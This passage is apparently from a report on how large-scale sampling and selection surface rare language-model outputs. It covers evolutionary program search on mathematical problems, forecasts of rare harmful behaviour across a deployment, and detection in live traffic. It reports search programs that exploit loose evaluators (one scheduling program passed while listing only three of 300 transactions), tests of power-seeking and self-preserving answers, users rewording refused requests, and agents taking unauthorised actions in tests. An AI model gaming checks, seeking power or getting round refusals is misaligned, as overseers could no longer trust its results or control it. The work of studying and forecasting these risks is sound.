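The first program outputs nearly empty grids. After at least 300 turns, costing $15 to $30 per grid size, the search found an 11-by-21 grid with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that no valid grid of that size can hold more, so 116 is the maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled the maximum for two other sizes in the same way. In 41 more open cases, their best grid fell short of the proven limit. They also tried seven cases where the maximum was already known, and matched it in only four.

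Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a construction, rather than programs that output one directly. The evaluator gives each program the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. A single call to the language model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of trials, each needing little compute and no further sampling from the model.

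### Why the n-fold cap no longer limits the run

Best-of-n makes an output at most n times as likely because all n draws come from one distribution. In an evolutionary loop, the selected program goes into the next prompt, so the next draws come from a different distribution. The n-fold limit still holds within each round, relative to a single draw from that round's prompt, but not for the run as a whole.

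Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and a program written from scratch contains all ten with probability 10^−20. The probability that a thousand fresh draws include such a program is at most 10^−17. Suppose also that, once the earlier improvements are in place, the model adds the next one in 1% of its edits. If the evaluator detects every improvement, the loop needs about 1,000 edits on average to produce a program with all ten.

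As in blockwise selection, the caps multiply from round to round. If each of 20 rounds draws 50 edits and keeps one, selection can make a particular chain of winning edits about 10^34 times as likely, although the software draws only 1,000 edits in total. Clean tests of the starting prompt don't protect against this either, because later rounds use prompts that did not exist when those tests took place.

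The selected program works like the hints described earlier, which supplied improbable choices in advance, except that here the evaluator finds those choices among the model's own outputs. Unlike a search that extends a partial text, the loop can also rewrite the beginning of a program after measuring how well the whole program performs.

Some systems also combine candidates. Suppose a solution needs two independent ideas, each of which appears in one draft in 1,000. Among 3,000 drafts, there is a 90% chance that both ideas appear, but only a 0.3% chance that at least one draft contains both. If the evaluator can recognise each idea separately, the system may complete the solution by combining two drafts.

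In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a more general argument for splicing. Long texts sampled ordinarily almost always fall in the typical set described earlier, but under certain assumptions a text spliced from independent samples can fall outside it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that falling outside the set doesn't make a text correct, and a splice may well be improbable only because its halves don't fit together. Their system therefore breaks each problem into smaller goals and scores candidates on how many they meet.

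### Results on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported the results for all of them, including some they tried only briefly. The system matched the best known result on most problems, improved on it in several, and did worse on others.

Some of the improvements were small. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In finite spaces of three, four and five dimensions, AlphaEvolve found sets whose sizes matched the best known formula in its two largest terms and improved the smaller ones. The four-dimensional set was close to one already published, although the researchers had not given the system that paper. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof for one construction, and a third system, AlphaProof,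 translated the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Advice in the prompt made a large difference. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found sets well short of the best known. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it immediately did better and eventually matched that size to leading order. They also found that experts in a problem got much better results than other users. Both findings make it hard to credit the results to the search loop alone.

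AlphaEvolve worked best when small improvements raised the score smoothly. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful. They think the system is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool when progress requires a deep new insight.

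The system also exploited loose evaluators. Some checks tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points, so a function could pass despite being negative between them. Others relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. False acceptances like these do more harm in an evolutionary loop than in a single selection, because the loop bases later candidates on the exploits it accepts.

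### How far volume went on open Erdős problems

A proof checker closes most of these loopholes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for difficulty and interest. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. A single agent, rather than an evolving population, worked on each problem for up to 72 hours and $300, with access to Lean and other software.

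Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
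| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

None of these successes looks like a one-in-a-million sample. Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and the other three on a third to a half of its few attempts. Every success on those three cost more than $300, so the gain may come more from longer attempts than from more attempts. Epoch AI did not vary the length and number of attempts separately.

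Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems. By the rule of three, its average chance of success on those attempts was probably below 1.7%. But for a single problem with three failures, the chance per attempt could be as high as 63%. Some failures may also come from the Lean format. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

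Several of the remaining problems were soon solved. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 problems as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's failed attempts at a problem were therefore weak evidence that it was out of reach.

Lists of successes are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In the benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They cite one project that did report its number of attempts, in which an agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine.

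In First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly for $36. A system built on the same model answered nine correctly for $1,888, about 52 times as much. With ten problems and one run each, some of the difference in scores could be luck.

### What fair comparisons leave of the advantage

Developers often present one run per problem as evidence for a new evolutionary strategy. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each strategy 40 independent times per task, with 200 proposals per run and the same small OpenAI model. On a task about routing data between cloud servers, EvoX had the worst average result across runs but the best result when the researchers compared each strategy's best run out of 40.

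The best way to divide a budget varied too. With a tenth of the full budget on a task about scheduling language models on servers, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 each. On another task, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 proposals per run, so continuing a run past that point wasted money that could have paid for more runs.

Counting proposals also leaves out how many tokens each one uses. Oved, Pony and colleagues reanalysed these 600 runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) and compared them with programs the model wrote independently from the task description. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, which grow longer as the search proceeds, so one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. A comparison with equal numbers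 of proposals gives evolution about six times as much computation.

When both methods used the same number of tokens, and after the researchers removed programs that exploited the evaluators, evolutionary search was at most 5% ahead of independent sampling on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and strategy, including one where it was slightly behind. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three pairs. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points arranged so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. On this problem, editing a good program kept improving the results.

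These figures may understate what evolution can reach, because the supply of independent samples limited the comparison to about a fifth of the evolutionary data, and the evolutionary scores were still rising at that point. Small percentage gaps can also matter a lot. On a circle-packing task, two evolutionary strategies led independent sampling by 4%, and the last doubling of independent samples did not improve their best score. Closing that gap by sampling might take an enormous number of draws, and a mathematical record can depend on far less than 4%.

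A broader comparison also found little benefit from elaborate strategies. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues gave 30 fixed search strategies equal budgets and found none reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems. The full OpenEvolve method came last. According to Oved and colleagues, the comparison did not include independent sampling or check the winning programs for exploits, so it can inform the choice of search strategy but does not show whether search is worthwhile.

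Farahbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the model should run the search itself. Their system keeps every past attempt in a database, and a coding agent decides which ones to revisit. On eleven tasks, the system matched or beat every earlier system that used the same model, though this evidence comes from its own developers. The finding is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' result, because an agent that can change strategy during a run doesn't need one fixed strategy that suits every problem.

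### Plateaus

Evolutionary runs often improve quickly and then stall. Suppose the best program scores 90 and belongs to a family of solutions that can reach at most 91. Another family could reach 95, but the model's first attempt at it scores 70. A loop that keeps only the highest scores will discard that attempt and keep refining the first family.

A similar problem arises when changes help only in combination. The loop must then find them all at once, just as a stepwise search must find several steps at once when its scorer can only score them together. Many systems therefore keep several separate populations, or the best program of each type, so that programs that start out weak have time to improve.

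*Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher that has not been peer reviewed, shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a plateau. Its main problem is to find a probability distribution over whole numbers that maximizes the probability that, in four independent draws, the first three add up to less than twice the fourth. The best known value is 0.4007. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.3890. In Ono Filho's loop, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.3897 within about 100 samples, then made no progress for 17 rounds. Tripling the time allowed for each program added only 0.0002.

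Ono Filho first suspected that the models were confined to one family of solutions and lacked the idea behind the record. A later analysis traced the obstacle to the evaluator's representation, a grid that allows only a limited range of whole numbers. The record is a limit that no finite grid can reach. Handwritten solutions based on the record's idea scored 0.3850 with 5,000 grid points and 0.3888 with four million, and the models' best solutions already had much the same structure as these. On two other problems, nearly every version of the loop stopped at the same value, and the cause is still unknown.

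Before that analysis, Ono Filho had tried giving the model the supposedly missing idea. Over three runs each, the average score was 0.352 with no hint and 0.327 with a written description of the idea. Starting from a working program based on the idea gave 0.375, but that program had scored 0.374 before the search began. The model followed the written description but implemented it poorly, so even a correct hint may not help a search past a plateau.

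### Separating proposer, evaluator and search rule

An evolutionary system combines a *proposer*, the model that writes candidates, with an evaluator and a search rule for choosing which candidates go into the next prompt. Published systems often change several of these at once, but each comparison below changes only one.

| Part changed | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer: a cheap model instead of an expensive one | AlphaEvolve and an inequality problem | About twice as many calls (Georgiev and colleagues) |
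| Proposer: Claude Opus 5 instead of a 30-billion-parameter model | Loop, grid and distribution problem | Score rose from 0.3816 to 0.3872 (Ono Filho) |
| Evaluator: added check that a schedule is complete | AdaEvolve's logged programs | Lead over independent sampling fell from 406% to 2% (Oved and colleagues) |
| Search rule: three strategies | Model, evaluator and Heilbronn problem | Leads of 23%, 27% and 28% (Oved and colleagues) |
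| Search rule: written notes, a named obstacle and rejection of duplicates | The 30-billion-parameter model and nine problems | Share of the gap to the record closed rose from 44% to 64% (Ono Filho) |

A better proposer can make the search almost unnecessary. On a problem about spacing 16 points, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program in the first round, before receiving any feedback, that slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published value, and later rounds produced nothing better. The advantage of an expensive model depends on the problem. In Georgiev and colleagues' tests, the cheap model beat the published bound on the inequality for a few dollars, but never found the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. Runs that included some cheap models sometimes beat runs that used only the best ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

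The search rule seems to matter more when the model proposing solutions is weak. Ono Filho's additions helped the 30-billion-parameter model on average, but the median gain across the nine problems was under 5 percentage points and the statistical evidence was marginal. With Claude Opus 5, single runs with and without the additions differed by at most 0.001 on the distribution problem. After 600 samples, the smaller model reached 0.3514 when the loop encouraged variety only by rejecting duplicates, and 0.3816 when it also kept notes on what had worked.

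The largest change in the table came from the evaluator. The task was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly, but AdaEvolve's winning program listed only three of them. The original evaluator checked that no transaction was listed twice, but not that all of them were listed. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this loophole, so a single run would probably have missed it. Once a run found it, selection spread it, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

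## Forecasting rare outputs across a large deployment

Someone running an evolutionary search chooses how many outputs to draw, but the number drawn from a public chatbot depends on its users, and it is now large enough for very improbable outputs to appear. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If a billion people each make one draw in a week, an output with a per-draw probability of 10^−9 has a 63% chance of appearing that week. With 1.2 billion people, the chance is 70%.

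### How many draws users make

Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reports that ChatGPT's daily prompts grew from one billion in December 2024 to more than 2.5 billion. By August 2025, OpenAI put the number above three billion, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, which cites CNBC. At three billion draws a day, an output with a probability of 10^−9 per draw appears about three times a day on average and has a 95% chance of appearing at least once on a given day.

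The 2025 count is probably too low for 2026. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. Message counts also exclude requests from software that calls the models directly. OpenAI reported that such software used more than 15 billion tokens a minute in 2026. If an average request uses 5,000 input and output tokens, that is another 4.3 billion requests a day.

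The table shows how small p can be if an output is to have an even chance of appearing at least once.

| Volume | Draws | Smallest p for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for each of a billion users | 10^9 | 7 × 10^−10 |
| One day at three billion messages | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^−10 |
| One year at that rate | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^−13 |

These figures assume that every message has the same chance of producing the output, which is true of few outputs. The proof with three unlikely decisions had a p of 5 × 10^−10 when a user asked for it. If every user asked for it, three billion messages a day would produce it once or twice a day. If only one message in a million is a request for it, there are 3,000 requests a day, and the proof appears about once in 1,800 years.

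Growth in volume also brings rarer outputs within reach only slowly. When a deployment grows from one billion to 2.5 billion prompts a day, it can reach outputs that are 2.5 times rarer in the same time. By contrast, a single hint in the prompt made the same proof a thousand times more likely. A forecast for a whole deployment therefore depends less on the exact number of messages than on how p varies between them.

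### Elicitation probabilities and three measures of risk

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that a single sampled reply shows a chosen behaviour. A query that the model refuses on nearly every attempt can still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. A test that samples one reply per query would almost always record that query as safe, just as it would a query with a probability of 10^−12.

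From the elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of n queries, Jones and colleagues define three measures:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one occurrence when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

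Two sets of 1,000 queries can have the same aggregate risk for very different reasons.

| Set of 1,000 queries | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency above 0.5 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query at 0.001 | 0.1% | 0 | 63% |
| One query at 0.63, the rest at zero | 63% | 0.1% | 63% |

In the second set, a developer who finds the dangerous query can block it, but an attacker who finds it can reuse it and succeed most of the time. The first set has no particular query to block. Jones and colleagues found cases like the first set in their data, where aggregate risk was high even though no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

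### Extrapolating the tail

A deployment of a million queries will probably contain a one-in-a-million query, and a test of 1,000 queries almost certainly will not. The method therefore has to estimate elicitation probabilities higher than any in the test. It begins by converting each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The inner part of the score, −ln p, is the surprise of the behaviour in nats. The score rises with p and can take any real value, so a forecast made on this scale never converts to a probability above 1.

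Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) is 1/n, whose logarithm is −ln n, so

−ln n = aQ + b, and Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

To return to a probability, reverse the definition of the score. The surprise at the threshold is e^(−Q), which gives

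−ln p = e^((ln n + b)/a) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, the surprise shrinks as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by the same fraction.

For example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have at least 10^−4. These are surprises of 13.8 and 9.2 nats, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the surprise by two thirds. In the formula, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. Repeating the multiplication gives the forecasts below. The last column is the chance of at least one occurrence if the model answers each query once, ignoring the lower 99% of queries.

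| Queries | Surprise at the top 1/n | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 nats | 10^−6 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 nats | 10^−4 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 nats | 0.002 (forecast) | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 nats | 0.017 (forecast) | 12% |
| 1 million | 2.7 nats | 0.065 (forecast) | 73% |

The average elicitation probability in this example is about 1.3 in a million, and you can calculate the last column from that average alone, using the ordinary formula for N draws. But a small test would probably get the average wrong, because about 63% of it comes from the top 0.01% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries has less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

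### Why the tail might follow a Gumbel law

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three types as the number of values grows. One is the *Gumbel distribution*. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

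where μ sets its location and β its spread. For large x this is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is the straight line −x/β + μ/β.

The mathematics does not determine which of the three types applies to a language model's scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A model's average penalty on new text falls roughly as a power of the computation used to train it, and they liken trying more queries to using more computation. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. They also plotted the measured tails, and many, but not all, were close to straight.

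The choice matters because a Gumbel tail on this scale implies that, if people send enough queries, at least one will elicit the behaviour nearly every time it is sent. One of the other two tail types has an upper limit. If no query from a given population could raise the elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000, the forecast of 0.065 in the example would be at least 65 times too high, and a test of 1,000 queries that peaked near 10^−4 would give little evidence of that limit.

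### How well the forecasts did

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then calculated the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before post-training would each reply with one particular sentence containing harmful information. Because the sentence was fixed, they could compute its probability in a single pass through the model, without sampling.

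They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each, and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they fitted a *log-normal* distribution to all the test queries, which treats the scores as a bell curve. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

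| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but the errors were very uneven. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer using the method would usually get a good estimate but sometimes a very wrong one, and would not know which kind they had.

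The Gumbel-tail method produced underestimates 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates here because they may lead a developer to release a model that will fail. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error in worst-query risk by about 0.7 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method but by less than 0.1 for the baseline, which draws mostly on ordinary queries and so gains little information about the tail from a larger test.

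A forecast for one exact sentence leaves out replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query's risk would exceed 0.5. A reply can contain a key term without giving usable instructions, so this measure is still a stand-in for actual harm.

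The method also worked on queries that nobody had designed as attacks. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under each prompt. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller on questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Those are the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when free to act.

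### From a test to billions of queries

The deployments in these tests were at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets. A day of ChatGPT messages is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to such volumes with only slightly more extrapolation along the same line. They could not check this because it would require generating millions or billions of queries.

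A small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extrapolated. In the worked example, the line implies that about one query in 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability above 0.5. If the measurement for the top 0.1% had come out three times too high or too low, the forecast would have been one query in 42 million or one in 1.7 trillion. At three billion queries a day, that is the difference between about 70 such queries a day and about one every year and a half.

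Errors of that size are likely. If the example's tail is exactly right, then in 90% of random tests of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability will fall between about 1 in 71,000 and 1 in 235. Fitting ten queries instead of one reduces this noise, but the ten come from the same small sample, and the highest of them affect the slope most. A developer could split the test queries into several sets, forecast from each, and see how much the forecasts differ. In the tests of behaviour frequency, averaging forecasts over many random test sets roughly halved the error.

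### Estimating the probability directly

A related line of research, *low-probability estimation*, studies how to measure a tiny probability with a fixed amount of compute. Wu and Hilton set out the problem for language models in their 2024 study of small models, described earlier. They used greedy decoding, so chance entered only through the random input, which is a different source of chance from that in Jones and colleagues' work. They asked how often the model would output a particular token.

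Wu and Hilton's first approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the token. Suppose 1 input in 100 million does so, and the software finds a new input distribution under which 1 in 10 does. If each triggering input is 10 million times more common under the new distribution, each success counts as one ten-millionth of a success. A thousand draws with 100 successes then give an estimate of 100 × 10^−7 / 1,000 = 10^−8, which is the true rate. They built one version that adjusts the probability of each input token separately and another that changes one token at a time while taking the others into account. The first did better on the smallest model and the second on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

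The weakness of importance sampling is that it must find at least one input that triggers the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

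*Activation extrapolation* avoids the search by running ordinary inputs, recording the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its logits), and estimating how often those numbers would reach values that produce the target token. The better of two versions splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial examples.

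The recombination assumes that the two parts vary independently, but the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the target token appears only when both parts take extreme values, and each part does so once in 10,000 runs. If the parts were independent, the token's probability would be 1 in 100 million. It would be 1 in 10,000 if they always became extreme together, and zero if one being extreme prevented the other from being extreme.

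Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton thought activation extrapolation was worth pursuing because it needs no bad inputs. Training a model to lower its estimate might therefore reduce failures that nobody has managed to trigger. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do.

### Scoring the estimates, and splitting a rare event into steps

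Comparing these methods requires a penalty for wrong estimates, and the choice of penalty can change which method ranks first. Wu and Hilton used the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, minus the ratio's natural logarithm, minus 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns whenever it finds no triggering input. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment.

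Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this penalty with one that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate r, it is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to r.

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when r is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. With a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low is penalized as much as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and a higher α penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives the earlier penalty. To compare tokens of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu also weight each penalty so that the same relative error counts about equally at 10^−5 and 10^−9.

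They also adapt *multilevel splitting*, a method from physics, to a model's activations. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones:

1. The software starts with a population of activations typical of ordinary inputs, and scores each by how close the target token's logit comes to the highest of the others.
2. It sets a threshold that a good share of the population passes, discards the rest, and copies the survivors to restore the numbers.
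3. It moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
4. It repeats the process with higher thresholds until the target token wins, and multiplies together the shares that passed.

If one activation in ten passes at each of eight levels, the estimate is 0.1^8, or 10^−8, even though no single level required an event rarer than 1 in 10. Stepwise search gains in the same way, by selecting at every step instead of waiting for twenty successes at once. Both methods depend on a score that rises along the way to the rare event.

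On the same small models and input distributions, Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, while multilevel splitting was closer to the truth on average but its errors varied more from token to token. With α at 1.5, splitting had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α at 2, recombination did better than splitting because its tendency to overestimate protects against underestimates, which are penalised more heavily. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer recombination because it errs high, but splitting's lower bias might suit someone with few human reviewers.

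The reference values also make the rarest comparisons uncertain. At a probability of 10^−9, the 4.3 billion runs behind each value contain only about four occurrences, which gives a standard error of 48%. Splitting introduces other errors because it draws activations from a fitted distribution, which can miss how they vary together in the extremes, and it may count activations that no actual text produces.

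### Why single tokens are a serious restriction

Both papers study a single output token, chosen without randomness, given inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. A harmful plan, however, spans thousands of tokens and often depends on what happens outside the model.

The methods also rely on a feature of the single-token case: the target token's logit gives a smooth measure of how close an input came to the rare event. No known number inside the model does this for a whole plan, and the earlier sections showed how the lack of a useful partial score hurts a search. Random strings of tokens also differ greatly from what users type, so even an exact probability for them would not give a rate for a deployment. The largest model in either paper has four layers, and nobody has shown that the results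 hold for a modern one.

Parulekar and Liu describe newer work that is closer to real use. Angell and colleagues (2026) fix a single query and estimate the probability that the model's full reply is harmful. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply to correct for the change. The result is an elicitation probability, which the Gumbel-tail method uses as input. Combining the two methods could avoid much of the computation needed to sample hundreds of replies to each query, although importance weights can become unreliable for long replies.

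### How a forecast can fail

The Gumbel-tail forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same population. This held in the experiments because the researchers drew both from one pool written by one model. Real users write in more languages, paste in long documents and ask for things that no test author imagined. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small beta test, which would help with this problem but not with changes after release.

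A small group of unusual queries can make the forecast wrong even when the test is a fair sample. If one query in 100,000 in the earlier example uses a technique that works half the time, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for a million queries is still a worst-query risk of 0.065. But a million queries will contain about ten that use the technique, each with an elicitation probability of 0.5. These queries form a separate part of the tail, which can't be predicted from a line fitted to the scores of ordinary queries.

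Users also change their queries in response to the model. Someone who gets a refusal rewords the request, and anyone who finds a wording that works can repeat it or pass it on. The share of queries likely to produce the rare output then rises, even though the model hasn't changed. Developers also block queries or retrain the model, and each change can alter the tail again.

A measured rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. For example, a laboratory might run a software agent 100 times with its safety filters switched off, on tasks chosen to provoke unauthorised actions, and see such actions in eight of the runs. The true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%. Applying the 8% rate to three billion messages a day would predict 240 million incidents a day, which is absurd. If only one message in 10,000 gives the agent a similar opportunity, and the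 filters stop 99% of attempts, the rate per message is 8 × 10^−8, or about 240 incidents a day. Both adjustments are guesses, and together they lower the estimate by a factor of a million.

A forecast also depends on how the behaviour is defined. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a whole harmful sentence, and also the probability of one key word once that sentence had begun. The second probability is necessarily higher, but it applies to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. Many services don't allow that, so the higher figure would overstate the risk from their users.

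### Measuring rates in real traffic

Counting occurrences in real traffic avoids guessing how users behave, but rare outputs are hard to count. A developer might examine a random 0.1% of messages, the same fraction that OpenAI sampled from recent accounts to study how people use ChatGPT. At three billion messages a day, the sample would contain three million. A behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would appear in the sample about three times a day, and one that occurs once in a billion would appear about once a year. Nobody can read that many messages, so software has to screen them first.

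False acceptances are a problem here too. Suppose one message in a million shows the behaviour, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but also flags one harmless message in 10,000. On a day with three billion messages, it flags about 2,700 real cases and 300,000 false ones, so the raw count would overstate the rate about a hundredfold. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the flagged messages, they should find about 89 real cases, which is enough to estimate the total number of real cases flagged to within about 20%.

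The cases the detector misses are harder to measure. About 300 would be among the three billion unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read around ten million to find one. Developers can instead plant known examples and see how many the detector catches, but planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones. A published rate for rare behaviour in real traffic is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's miss rate and the number of cases people checked.

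Counting occurrences also gives no warning before the first one. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic instead. When the model refuses a suspicious query, the developer can run the same query another hundred times in private. If three of the hundred replies show the behaviour, the query's elicitation probability is about 3%, and the developer has learned this before any user has seen a harmful reply. By repeating this as traffic arrives, the developer could also check whether the tail still follows the fitted line. If none of the hundred replies show the behaviour, the elicitation probability could still be up to about 3%, so the most closely watched queries would need many more replies.

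## Users and online communities as selectors of rare outputs

A developer's logs contain every reply a chatbot gives, but most people outside the company see only the replies that users choose to share. Someone who generates ten answers to the same prompt and posts the best one, judging by their own taste, is running best-of-10. Any given output is therefore at most ten times as likely to appear in the post as in a single reply.

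### Regenerating, posting and reposting

People choose less consistently than software does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a platform that shows a user K samples and trains its next model on the one the user picks. The user's choice follows the soft best-of-n rule, where each sample's reward, from −1 to 1, measures how well it suits the user. τ replaces λ, and a smaller τ makes the user more likely to pick the sample with the highest reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) uses the same rule with τ fixed at 1. If one of ten replies has a reward of 1 and the other nine have 0, the user picks the best one 23% of the time at τ = 1, 45% at τ = 0.5 and 94% at τ = 0.2.

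Reposting adds further rounds of selection. Suppose 10,000 people each generate ten jokes on the same subject and post their favourite, and readers then push one post to the top of a feed. If everyone has the same taste, the top post is the best of 100,000 draws. If the kind of joke everyone likes most has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each draw, it has a 63% chance of topping the feed, although a reader who asks once will almost never get it. Real tastes differ, and a post can also spread because its author is famous, so the effective number of draws is smaller. Some products make sharing easy. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports that Microsoft let users of its Bing chatbot share replies on social networks or by link.

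### When a prompt spreads

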